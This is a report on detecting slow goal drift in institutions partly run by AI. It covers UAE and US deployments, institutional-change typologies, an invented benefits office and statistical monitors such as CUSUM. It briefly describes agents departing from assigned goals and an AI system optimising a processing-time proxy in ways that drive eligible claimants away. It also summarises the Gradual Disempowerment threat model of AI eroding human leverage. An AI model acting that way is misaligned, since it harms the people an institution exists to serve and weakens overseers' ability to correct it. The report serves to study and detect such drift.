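# Detecting slow goal drift in institutions partly run by AI systems

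## What it means for an institution partly run by AI to lose its purpose slowly

Goal drift is the cumulative movement of an institution's effects away from its purpose, without an authorised decision to change that purpose. The problem is older than computers. Clerks lengthen a form, managers move a deadline, and after some years an agency mostly does something other than what the legislature set it up to do. Drift matters more now because governments and firms are starting to let artificial intelligence (AI) make some of these small adjustments, and AI can make them far more often than a committee can meet to consider them.

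In this report, an institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures together with the organisation that applies them, such as a benefits agency, a hospital trust or a court. Its institutional purpose is what a lawful authority set it up to achieve, as stated in its statute, charter or mandate and as lawfully amended since. This definition relies on a document, rather than on what staff believe or what the institution happens to do, because drift can only be judged against a stated purpose. But statutes are often vague, and some give an agency two conflicting aims. Where the text leaves the purpose open, people can disagree in good faith about whether the institution has drifted.

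A process adjustment is a small change to how staff or machines do the work, such as a new threshold, form field, routing rule or review step. An office that never made one would soon work badly, because its caseload and the world outside keep changing. Goal drift is a change in the institution's effects, so an institution can drift a long way while its procedure manual stays the same. Even a complete rewrite of the manual involves no goal drift if the same people still get the same help.

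Political scientists usually use "drift" to mean that last possibility, in which the rules stay the same while a changed environment alters their effect, as when inflation erodes a cash benefit whose amount is fixed by law. It is one of four types in their classification of gradual change. The others are layering (adding new rules beside the old ones), conversion (putting old rules to new uses) and displacement (replacing old rules). All four can move an institution away from its purpose, so this report uses "goal drift" for the whole problem and "drift by neglect" for the narrower type. Some AI researchers also use "goal drift" for an AI system's departure from the goal someone gave it, which this report calls "agent drift".

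### Reform, error and agent drift

Lawful reform can look exactly like goal drift from outside. Suppose a parliament narrows the eligibility rules for a disability benefit, and the agency pays a third fewer people the next year. The agency's effects have changed, but so has its purpose, because parliament had the authority to change it and did so. The test for distinguishing reform from drift is whether such a decision exists, regardless of whether its results are good. Delegation makes this test harder to apply. Managers usually have the power to set a deadline or a risk threshold, so every process adjustment may be lawful even though nobody with authority over the purpose has considered the adjustments' combined effect. The managers' power to make each adjustment does not authorize the overall change.

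An ordinary error is a departure from the current procedure. If a software fault rejects every claim from one postcode, a judge hearing an appeal can find the error by comparing the decision with the rules. In a case of goal drift, the same judge may find nothing wrong, because the claimant missed a valid deadline. A quality check that compares sampled decisions with the current procedure will therefore pass an office that has drifted, however many files it samples. An error can turn into goal drift, though, if staff rewrite the procedure to fit the fault instead of repairing the fault.

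An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps toward a goal with little human direction. Agent drift, which researchers have measured in experiments, is the agent's departure from the goal that people assigned it. It may contribute to an institution's goal drift, but either can occur without the other. An agent instructed to shorten the average processing time can pursue that goal for years and succeed partly because claimants with complicated lives abandon the new forms. In that case, the institution drifts while the agent keeps to its goal. An agent may also depart from its task without harming the institution, because a reviewer discards its output. Even a perfect test of the agent would therefore not show whether the institution has drifted.

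### Where AI already helps to run institutions

Much depends on the job people give the AI. It may carry out a procedure that people wrote, draft a new one for people to adopt, or change the procedure directly. Only the last is fully a process adjustment by AI, and it has the least public evidence.

The most ambitious plan is from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would convert half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems made of AI agents) within two years. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he says that AI would not only carry out tasks but also manage operations and "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". The same statement describes the method as "redesigning government policies, processes, and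 procedures based on AI capabilities", and says the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards. Such real-time improvements are process adjustments, so the statement is good evidence that a government intends to let AI make them, but not that any AI system there has yet done so.

Later statements leave it unclear how much authority the systems will have. Dubai Eye's *UAE steps up Agentic AI drive for next phase of government transformation* reports that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, told a workshop that the government would use AI to help design public services, policies and procedures. It also gives a higher target, 75 per cent, for the ministry's own operations. A person could still decide whether to adopt a procedure that AI helped design. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government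 Operations* (2026) attributes the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" to Huda Al Hashimi, the official in charge of the strategy work, and that slogan also leaves room for a person to make the decision.

The first agents do more modest work within existing procedures. Dubai Protocol reported that the government launched four in May 2026, including one for procurement. According to The National (2026), another gives customer-service staff quick access to information, and a third manages IT services and helps technical teams solve faults.

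On 25 November 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), its targets include training 80,000 federal employees in AI, cutting the time government operations take by at least half, improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent, and keeping at least 90 per cent of the systems on secure government hosting. The accuracy target comes closest to a check on purpose, but an output can be accurate under a procedure that has drifted from its purpose. A service could meet all four targets while reaching fewer of the people it exists to serve.

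The UAE's AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, has also described a planned monitoring mechanism, which is the subject of Sky News Arabia's *The UAE reveals for the first time an "agents' control tower" to follow AI decisions* (2026, in Arabic). A control tower could follow agents' decisions well without tracking changes in the procedures behind them. Internal auditors are among the few people in any organisation with a duty to notice such changes, but Aletihad (2026) reported that the teams moving half of institutional operations to AI agents cover internal audit, along with human resources, finance and procurement.

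In the United States, a shortage of staff is putting pressure on human oversight of AI. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, spoke about keeping a "human in the loop", which means having a person check what an AI system does. "I think that's untenable in our industry or in government," he said, because the department no longer has the resources. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, also reports that his conditions included minimal privileges for each agent, a sound risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop.

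This is one official's opinion about staffing, not department policy, and Rojas did not propose that AI should change procedures, which an agent with truly minimal privileges could not do. His remark still bears on goal drift, because a department that cannot afford people to check an AI system's tasks is unlikely to find people to check its process adjustments. The process would then lack a veto point, a step where someone can block a change before it takes effect. The monitoring he described is a security measure, so it might well catch an intruder but would probably miss a slightly shorter deadline.

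AI is more directly involved in writing the rules themselves in American rulemaking, where federal agencies write regulations with the force of law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and, according to one staff member, had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel told a meeting, adding that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter put Gemini's share of the work at 80 to 90 per cent, and one attendee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread. There is some reason to discount the enthusiasm, because two technology officials in the administration doubted the general counsel's claim that the department was the "point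 of the spear", and one called it marketing.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions related uses reported by other agencies, including tools that sort public comments on proposed rules and a Treasury tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. Identifying rules to remove comes closer to changing an institution than drafting text does, although officials must still act on the tool's suggestions.

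The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to publish a proposed regulation and take comments before it binds anyone. A regulation drafted by AI therefore still leaves a dated text that anyone can compare with the one before it, but AI's contribution stays hidden. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected. She argues that the presumption of regularity, the courts' habit of assuming that officials have done their work properly, made more sense when agencies could be presumed to control the writing of their own rules. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a related concern,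 that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

Process adjustments tend to be less visible than regulations. The Act exempts rules of internal agency procedure from the comment stage, and a routing rule or the cut-off for a risk score may exist only as a software setting. Whether anyone can later reconstruct that setting's history depends on what the agency kept. Under new guidance from the US National Archives, agencies' use of AI does not automatically create federal records, according to Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. The guidance does set out when agencies should preserve AI-related material, so a log of adjustments might qualify for preservation, but an auditor could not count on finding one.

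None of these accounts documents an AI system changing a public agency's procedures without a person adopting the change. The following example therefore goes beyond the public evidence, though not beyond what the UAE government has said it wants.

### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a statute sets up a benefits office to pay an income supplement to everyone who is eligible. Officials have put an AI system in charge of the office's everyday procedures. It cannot change the statute's eligibility rules, but it can change how the office applies them, and it makes five process adjustments a week. For each one, a supervisor receives a note with the old setting, the new setting and the reason.

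In one plausible week, the office makes five adjustments. Claimants with irregular earnings must now send three months of bank statements instead of two, because caseworkers kept writing back to ask for the third. The time limit for answering a request for documents falls from 28 days to 26, since nearly everyone who answers does so within 14. The fraud threshold, the risk score at which the office holds a claim for investigation, drops from 80 to 79 out of 100 after investigators find several false claims just below it. Claims with a gap in the address history move from the general queue to a specialist team, which knows such cases better but takes longer. The fifth adjustment removes a redundant signature from a form.

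A sensible supervisor would probably approve all five. Each has an honest reason, and none changes who is eligible. But with all five in place, a woman who does casual work and has spent the past two months on friends' sofas has more documents to find and less time to find them. Her claim is more likely to be put on hold, and it sits in a slower queue. If she gives up, the office's files will show an incomplete claim rather than a failure to pay an eligible person. The AI system has done as instructed, the staff have followed the procedure, and no legislature has voted to pay fewer people.

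One such week is not goal drift, but a few years of them could be, depending on whether the adjustments lean in one direction and whether later ones undo earlier ones. The supervisor's notes are a poor guide to either, because they support only a rolling comparison, in which she judges each version against the one just before it. To see the cumulative change, she would need a fixed reference, an authorised earlier state against which to judge all later ones. The woman on the sofa may notice the trouble at once, but she has no power over the procedures. The detection lag therefore runs from the start of a cumulative change until someone able to act on it recognises it.

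Evidence about how long that lag might be has to come from several neighbouring fields. Political scientists have classified how institutions change gradually, and mathematical models show when small changes add up or cancel out. There are historical cases with known dates, and records of welfare systems that governments automated. Psychologists have tested whether people notice gradual change, and AI researchers have given agents long-running goals and watched what happened. Accountants, medical device regulators and legislators have written rules for changes that accumulate. For each, the question is whether anyone would have noticed the change, who would have noticed it, and how soon.

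## Four types of gradual institutional change, applied to AI process adjustments

The British House of Lords grew out of informal talks between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth it was a hereditary chamber at the centre of politics. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it but never did. Governments of three parties changed it gradually. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one sharply reduced the number of hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 the chamber, once a stronghold of the aristocracy, had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

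Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) opens with the reform of the House of Lords because the political science of the time explained it badly. Scholars had good theories of why rules persist and why they collapse in a crisis, but little to explain changes that look minor one at a time and often become visible only over a longer period than most studies cover. Parliament authorised each change to the Lords, so they were lawful reform, not goal drift. But the same kinds of change can happen without any authorised decision about an institution's purpose, and the kind of change affects which records an auditor would need.

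### What happens to the old rules

The classification goes back to a 2005 inventory by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen. It sorts changes by what happens to the old rules and whether new ones are introduced. A dash in the table means the question hardly applies because the old rules are gone.

| | Displacement | Layering | Drift by neglect | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people remove the old rules? | Yes | No | No | No |
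| Do they neglect the old rules? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Does the impact or use of the old rules change? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do they introduce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Displacement can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow. In China and Cuba, market institutions developed in competition with state-controlled ones, which eroded as more people defected to the market ones.

Layering adds new rules while leaving the old ones in place. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of a school system that adds a voucher option and keeps everything else. Over time, the vouchers are likely to interfere with neighbourhood schools and their local financing. Similarly, European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, which Social Democrats defended, so they added voluntary private pensions and hoped the balance would shift towards the private ones.

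In drift by neglect, the rules stay the same while the world changes. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by not reassigning parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there, so rural votes came to count for more than urban ones. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives a simpler example, the US minimum wage. It is not indexed to inflation, so it loses value every year in which prices rise and Congress does nothing.

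Conversion also leaves the wording of the rules unchanged, but people use them for a new purpose. New leaders gradually turned the YMCA from a mainly religious mission into a broad community organisation. The use of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 changed more sharply. Congress meant it to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", but American corporations persuaded federal courts that organising a union was also in restraint of trade.

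The table has a "no" for layering in the row on the impact of old rules, yet Mahoney and Thelen define layering as adding rules in a way that changes how the original ones structure behaviour. The voucher example only works if the old rules start to have different effects. The "no" probably means that nobody reinterprets the old rules directly, but a person coding real cases would have to decide whether to read it that way.

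### Vetoes, discretion and a disagreement about what they predict

Two conditions are supposed to determine which type occurs. One is whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block a change, through formal veto points or by other means. The other is discretion, the room a rule leaves to whoever interprets or enforces it. A rule that pays unemployment benefit only to people "actively seeking work" leaves a good deal of room, since someone has to decide how much seeking is enough. Crossing the two conditions gives Mahoney and Thelen's predictions:

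| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto possibilities** | Layering | Drift by neglect |
| **Weak veto possibilities** | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong defenders can stop anyone from removing a rule, but that power does not let them stop others from adding rules beside it or force an update when circumstances change. When the people applying a rule have little discretion, they cannot easily bend it, so those who want change must add rules or replace them. When defenders are weak and the wording is loose, reinterpreting the rule is the easy way to change it.

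They adapted this table from the work of Jacob Hacker, whose own version has different answers. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) disputed other scholars' conclusion that the American welfare state had survived the conservative governments of the 1980s and 1990s largely intact. He agreed that most programmes had kept their formal rules. But earnings had become less stable, more families had a single parent, and job losses were more often permanent, so the same programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Opponents of the welfare state could therefore reduce its coverage without repealing anything, by blocking updates to the programmes.

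His central example is a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a 1974 law on workplace benefits. The clause, which hardly anyone noticed at the time, exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, which also let them stop sharing medical risks with other firms. After that, they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, and they had the lobbying strength to do it.

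Hacker distinguishes three ways protection can shrink: legislators change the rules on eligibility or benefits, officials change how they carry out the rules, or the risks themselves change. The studies he criticised were by specialists who had worked on the subject for years, yet they concentrated on changes made by legislators. Anyone who plans to audit an institution by reading its rulebook should worry about missing the other two kinds of change.

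Hacker's table uses similar conditions, but the outcome changes in every cell. He also counts strong public support for a programme, along with low discretion, as a barrier to redirecting it. With strong vetoes, he expects drift by neglect where discretion is low and conversion where it is high. With weak vetoes, he expects layering where discretion is low and open revision or repeal where it is high.

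Mahoney and Thelen assume that people who can veto a change in the rules can usually also veto a change in how the rules are used, so strong vetoes make conversion difficult. Hacker instead sees conversion as what people resort to when they cannot get the rules changed. His view seems to fit an office partly run by AI better, because a legislature that can block an amendment to a benefits statute will not see a new reading of an existing form.

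### The benefits office, type by type

Displacement is the easiest change to find in the invented benefits office. When the AI system replaces a 28-day time limit with one of 26 days, the supervisor's note records both figures, and anyone who compares the oldest settings with the newest will see how far the limit has moved. The notes are less help with displacement by competition. If the system opened a fast online channel and moved staff time to it from telephone claims, the rulebook would still list both channels for as long as the telephone line existed. Monthly figures on claims and waiting times for each channel would show that the telephone channel had nearly closed.

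Layering suits this system particularly well because the system is not allowed to change the statute's eligibility rules. Like a reformer who faces a strong veto, it can only add things. Say it adds one check a month for claims that look doubtful, such as a phone call to confirm identity, a comparison with tax data or a query about a previous address. After three years the office has 36 checks that the legislature never discussed. An official can defend adding a check more easily than removing one, so checks may stay once they are added. The log would contain every check, but the statute and the original application form would be unchanged. The best evidence would be how many requests a claimant receives, how many documents she must find and how many days she waits for a decision, compared with the same figures from the first year.

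As an example of conversion, suppose a rule lets the office close a claim if the claimant has "failed to cooperate". Staff wrote it for people who repeatedly refused an interview. The AI system, instructed to cut processing time, begins to treat a single unanswered message as a failure to cooperate. The rule's wording hasn't changed, so comparing the old and new rulebooks would not reveal the shift. The supervisor might not get a note either, if the office counts only new settings as adjustments, because this is a new reading of an old one. The closure records would show the shift if they state what the claimant did and not just which rule applied. A replay test, which runs a stored set of past cases through today's procedures, would also show it, because claims that once stayed open would now be closed.

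Drift by neglect leaves no entry in a log of changes, because no setting changes. Imagine that the office sends any claimant who earns more than £200 a week to a slower manual review. If wages rise by 3 per cent a year and the threshold stays the same, then after ten years it applies to people whose earnings would have been about £149 at the start. To find the problem, an auditor would need a list of unchanged settings, showing when each was set and how many people it now affects. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) make the general point in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that this kind of inaction is difficult to see and that strong evidence is needed to show it.

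An AI system that reviews every setting each week could raise the £200 threshold in line with wages, which a busy manager may forget to do for a decade. Whether it does so depends on its instructions. If a stale threshold improves the measure the system is told to improve, perhaps by discouraging claimants and so shortening the queue, its instructions give it no reason to correct the threshold.

### Discretion moves to whoever writes the code

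Front-line staff have traditionally held much of an agency's discretion. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how automation moves that discretion to the lawyers, analysts and programmers who turn the law into code. They drew on the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, where officials had once judged individual files. Computers then began to guide officials through each case on a screen, and eventually software made nearly all the decisions, leaving staff to answer questions and deal with complaints.

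A caseworker applying the phrase "actively seeking work", for example, can decide that a man who applied for one job this week while caring for a sick child has done enough. A programmer has to turn the phrase into something a computer can test, such as three applications a week, which settles the question for every claimant at once. Bovens and Zouridis worried about accountability, since the designers were in effect making rules without a legislator's mandate. But the code had one advantage for an auditor, because it stayed the same until someone changed it, and each change had a date and usually the name of the person who made it.

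An AI system that can also rewrite the rule loses much of that advantage. It may lower the requirement to two applications in a weak labour market and raise it to four the next spring. This brings back discretion, but the system applies it to everyone at once, whereas a caseworker applies it to one person at a time, usually after some contact with that person. When caseworkers start to read a rule more strictly, they seldom all do so on the same day, so for a while two similar claimants get different answers, and one of them complains. If every decision changes together, no caseworker is still applying the old reading, so nobody can point to a similar claimant who is getting a different answer.

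This also complicates the use of the two-by-two table, because the office belongs in two cells at once. The statute is well protected, since only the legislature can amend it, and its general wording leaves plenty of discretion. The settings underneath are weakly protected, by one supervisor with a pile of notes, and the software applies them without discretion. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts displacement for the settings and drift by neglect for the statute, while Hacker's predicts conversion for the statute. All these predictions could be right at once. Replacing one time limit with another displaces a setting, and many such replacements together turn a statute meant to pay people into one that mostly screens them. An auditor could miss this change by looking only at the statute, whose text is stable, or only at the settings, where each of the many replacements is small and reasonable.

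### Change without a plotter

So far "conversion" has included the case of the unanswered message, but the original definition is stricter. Mahoney and Thelen attribute conversion to the "strategic redeployment" of rules by actors who exploit their ambiguities, as corporations did when they deliberately turned the Sherman Act against unions. A system can shorten processing times without having any goal for who should get an income supplement.

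The theory is not quite consistent about whether change must be intended. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen define even drift by neglect as deliberate, with people holding rules in place while the context shifts. Hacker had earlier allowed that drift may be wholly inadvertent, and Mahoney and Thelen accept that institutional change can be a by-product of struggles in which nobody sought it. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, nevertheless finds that the two-by-two tables rest on a tacit assumption that change results from deliberate strategies by powerful elites. He adds that the tables leave out processes from below, such as widespread failure to comply with a rule, on which the wider theory also depends.

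One role in the theory resembles an optimising system. Mahoney and Thelen describe "opportunists", who neither defend an institution nor try to overturn it but use whatever possibilities it offers for their own ends. They associate this role with conversion. In France, a Socialist government passed laws in 1982 to strengthen trade unions within firms. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to build company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker. An AI system with a speed target likewise takes whatever routes the rules leave open. The comparison does not extend to motive, because the French employers disliked organised labour and presumably welcomed the weakening of the unions.

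Older sociological accounts rely less on strategy. In 1911 Robert Michels described how the German Social Democrats, a party committed to democracy, came under the control of a small group of leaders. A mass party needed full-time officials, the officials became hard to replace, and keeping the organisation safe gradually took priority over its purpose. The leaders also had an interest in their own positions, so his account still depends partly on motive.

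In a 1940 essay, Robert Merton argued that bureaucracies train officials to follow rules so reliably that following them, at first a means, becomes an end. He called this the displacement of goals, which differs from the displacement of rules in the typology. One of his illustrations was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials, none of whom wanted to change immigration policy, refused him citizenship because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent the time at an American base.

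The process Merton described took years of training and habit. An AI system can skip that stage because the people who set it up give it the means as its goal on the first day. The instruction to "shorten the average processing time" stands in for the actual goal, "pay eligible people promptly". The gap between the two matters more as the system finds more ways to act on the instruction.

For detection, it makes sense to call a change conversion whenever the wording stays the same but the use shifts, whether or not anyone planned it. Historians usually find conversion by looking for people who wanted it and left speeches, lobbying records or court filings. That method does not carry over to an optimising system, which may leave no such records. The nearest equivalent is the instruction the system received, along with the name of whoever chose it.

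The person who sets a target for an AI system may intend the change that follows. A minister who wants fewer claimants, and knows that faster processing tends to reduce their number, can set a speed target and leave the system to meet it. According to *Litigating Policy Drift*, when ordinary drift happens through neglect, policymakers can plausibly deny that they intended a controversial outcome. Giving the target to an AI system would make the same denial plausible for conversion, so an auditor who finds no plan in the logs should not conclude that nobody had one.

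### Staff as informal veto points

The old benefits office stayed close to its purpose partly because of things its staff did that weren't in any rulebook. Caseworkers phoned claimants who had missed a deadline, a clerk told her manager that the new form was absurd, and when an instruction seemed cruel, staff carried it out slowly or not at all. According to a recent argument about AI, such human involvement is one of the main reasons institutions serve people.

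In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that states respond to their citizens because they need them, not by nature. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, an educated workforce and people who obey most laws without being forced. It also needs officials, who interpret rules with some judgement and can question or refuse an order. This dependence may do more than elections to steer a state, but it is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it. If AI systems come to do the work and generate the revenue, the dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve people. The drift can occur, they write, "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

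They write about the whole of society and think the process could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. But the part about officials also applies to a single agency and fits the typology rather well. Mahoney and Thelen count any means of blocking a change as a veto possibility, including means outside the formal institution and power over how people apply a rule. By that definition, an office with 400 caseworkers has its formal veto points and several hundred weak informal ones. None of the caseworkers can stop a policy, but together they can make a bad one slow, expensive and embarrassing. If an AI system takes over their work, those informal vetoes will disappear, even if every formal one remains on the organisation chart.

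The evidence for the claim about revenue is stronger than the evidence for the claim about staffing. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and tend to be less accountable to citizens whose taxes they do not need. These states are reasonable evidence about revenue, but they employ human officials, police and soldiers like any other state, so they offer little evidence about staffing. For the staffing claim, Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on research about how front-line workers use judgement. That research shows that such workers have discretion, but does not show that an agency drifts once they leave.

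Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on people to notice the problem and stop it, because pressure in one part of society spills into others. Companies that profit from replacing workers will use the profits to influence both government and public opinion. For similar reasons, they doubt that markets, culture and the state will keep one another in check. Links between these systems can spread a problem as easily as contain it, as when the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and attitudes. A remedy in one place may also move the burden to another. For example, if the state supports everyone who loses work to AI, people come to depend on the state at a time when it needs them less.

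These replies are stronger for a whole society than for one office. When a benefits agency drifts, outsiders such as courts, journalists, legislators and angry claimants may well notice particular injustices. It is less clear that they would notice the cumulative effect.

A different objection is that human discretion also causes drift. Hacker cites Michael Lipsky's phrase "bureaucratic disentitlement" for benefits that shrink through front-line administrators' decisions, without any change in the law. A caseworker with the discretion to help a claimant may also use it to quietly refuse one out of prejudice or fatigue. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI administration to bring less low-level corruption. Removing several hundred informal vetoes would remove harmful ones as well as useful ones, and nobody has a good count of either.

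Vetoes also block repairs. According to Hacker's evidence, American social programmes fell behind because the political system's many veto points let opponents stop every attempt to update them. An agency with fewer people able to object might fix an outdated threshold in a week. Losing informal vetoes therefore probably does not raise the risk of every type of change equally. It makes displacement, layering and conversion easier, but might make drift by neglect less common, provided someone has told the system to look for it.

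### How well the typology holds up

Scholars have used these four types widely, but many are unhappy with them. Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann (2017), in *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, reviewed the peer-reviewed empirical studies that applied the theory between 2005 and 2015. They tested the standing complaints that the theory's concepts are unclear, that its account of who acts and why is too static, and that it explains too little. They found considerable quantitative support for these complaints. They also found that scholars who tried to repair the theory tended to stretch its concepts or invent new ones, which weakened it further. Van der Heijden (2011), in *Institutional Layering*, had already observed that the idea of layering had changed incrementally over 60 years of use.

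The types overlap even in the founding texts. Mahoney and Thelen cite American workplace safety as an example of drift by neglect, because the law stayed the same while successive presidents enforced it with varying vigor. But a president who tells an agency to read its powers narrowly is reinterpreting a rule, which is conversion. Clear tests would help distinguish the types, but Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that earlier work had not supplied them.

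The classification also works best in hindsight, but an auditor has to judge a change while it is still under way. In 1911 nobody could have known whether cutting the powers of the House of Lords was a step toward abolishing the chamber or saving it. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether a change was fundamental. Capoccia notes that the answer depends on what one takes to be the institution's inner logic, and that without agreement on this the question risks becoming merely semantic. A written purpose reduces this problem for a benefits office, though much of it would remain if the statute were vague.

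The most serious gap for detecting goal drift is that the four types don't show whether a change moves an institution toward or away from its purpose. Conversion can rescue a purpose as well as defeat it. The US Congress created a deliberately weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, but officials, civil rights groups and courts then interpreted the law so broadly that it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Similarly, if an AI system has added 36 checks, we can classify the change as layering without knowing whether more or fewer eligible people now get paid.

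Capano and Howlett (2026) argue in *The Politics of Detail* that the four types describe how a policy changes but not which of its working details have changed. They propose recording those details directly, along nine dimensions. Three concern the goal: whom the policy targets, what outcome it should produce and by when. The other six concern the means, including how strict and how automatic the policy is, how much it spends, which bodies carry it out and who monitors them. Comparing these dimensions before and after a reform distinguishes real changes from old practices under new names. One of the two researchers, working with a colleague, made this comparison for eight Italian reforms.

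They also reject the common view that big changes start with new ideas at the top and the details follow. In North America, officials relaxed drug-law enforcement and penalties over several decades, and the accumulated adjustments eventually helped bring about the legalisation of cannabis in some places. A scholar using the four types might have called the early years conversion or drift by neglect, and the last step displacement, although the process was continuous.

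Of the benefits office's five adjustments that week, this method would record three as stricter (the extra bank statement, the shorter time limit and the lower fraud threshold), one as a change in who handles the claim, and one, the missing signature, as slightly more lenient. One week of this means little, but a hundred weeks with the same balance would show a clear drift toward strictness, which the four types alone would never reveal. The method could still miss some changes in such an office, because Capano and Howlett work from legislation and administrative guidance, and a fraud threshold may appear in neither. A tally also counts every change equally, although the loss of one signature may matter to nobody and a deadline two days shorter may make a woman with no fixed address lose her claim.

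## Mathematical models of small changes that add up

The invented benefits office makes five process adjustments a week. Suppose each one lowers the share of eligible people the office pays by 0.02 percentage points. In an area with 100,000 eligible people, 20 fewer people receive the supplement after each adjustment. After a year the office has made 260 adjustments, and the share has fallen by 260 × 0.02 = 5.2 points, or 5,200 people. The supervisor approved every adjustment, but her approval limits only the size of each one, not how many the office makes.

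She could set a stricter limit on each step. To guarantee a loss of no more than one point a year, she would have to refuse any adjustment that costs more than 1/260 of a point, about 0.004, and she has no way to measure an effect that small. The weekly share also goes up and down for reasons unrelated to procedures. Say this noise has a standard deviation of one point, so that the observed share is within one point of its true level in about two weeks out of three. (An office that pays 90 per cent of eligible people, and estimates the share by checking a random 900 of them each week, would get this much noise from sampling alone.)

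An analyst could measure one adjustment by comparing the average of the n weeks before it with the average of the n weeks after it. The standard deviation of that difference is the square root of 2/n. For an effect of 0.02 points to be twice that standard deviation, n must be 20,000, so the analyst would need about 385 years of data on each side of the adjustment.

Small changes can largely cancel out. If each adjustment were equally likely to raise or lower the share by 0.02 points, the total change after a year of 260 adjustments would typically be about 0.02 × √260, or 0.3 points, up or down. But if 60 per cent of adjustments lower the share and 40 per cent raise it, the expected fall is about one point after a year and more than ten after a decade. The random variation grows much more slowly, to about one point after a decade, so in the long run even a slight bias in one direction outweighs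 it.

### Three monitors for the same decline

The reference is the share authorised at the start, and the shortfall y(t) is the reference minus the share the office paid in week t. If the share declines steadily by 0.1 points a week, the expected shortfall in week t is 0.1 × t points, and y(t) is that amount plus noise.

In a rolling comparison, the supervisor looks at y(t) − y(t − 1), the change since last week. Its expected value is 0.1 points in both week 2 and week 200. Because both weeks' measurements are noisy, the standard deviation of the difference is √2, or about 1.4 points. If she sets an alarm at three standard deviations, noise alone will trigger it about once in 740 weeks. With the decline, the alarm will go off about once in 590 weeks, and noise alone would have triggered roughly four in five of those alarms.

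With a fixed reference, she looks at y(t) itself and sets the alarm at three points, again three standard deviations. The expected shortfall grows by 0.1 points a week, so it reaches three points in week 30. The first alarm usually comes sooner, because noise in a single week can push the observed shortfall over the limit. In week 20, for example, the expected shortfall is two points, so the alarm goes off if noise adds at least one more, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Multiplying the weekly chances of no alarm gives an average first alarm at about 18.5 weeks and a chance below 1 per cent of no alarm by the end of week 30.

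A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls that would look unremarkable one at a time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + y(t) − k)

Here S(t) is the running total after week t, starting from zero. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps ordinary noise from building up. Taking the larger of zero and the new total keeps a run of good weeks from hiding a later decline. The alarm goes off when S(t) exceeds a threshold, h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k at half the shift one wants to detect quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A common choice for h is 5.

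Without noise, the expected shortfall stays at or below 0.5 for the first five weeks, so the total stays at zero. Week 6 adds 0.1, week 7 adds 0.2, and so on. After n weeks of additions, the total is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 0.05 × n(n + 1). The total is 4.5 in week 14 and 5.5 in week 15, when the alarm goes off.

*Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024), a manual for statistical software, reproduces published average detection times that account for noise. For the same decline of 0.1 standard deviations per period, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a slightly higher threshold of 5.62 gives its first alarm after 14.7 periods on average, compared with 19.1 for a fixed limit of 3.069 standard deviations.

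| Monitor | Alarm without noise | Average first alarm with noise | Average weeks between false alarms if nothing declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling comparison, limit of three standard deviations | Never | About week 590 | About 740 |
| Fixed reference, limit of three standard deviations | Week 30 | About week 18.5 | About 740 |
| Fixed reference, CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 | Week 15 | Slightly before week 14.7 | About 930 |

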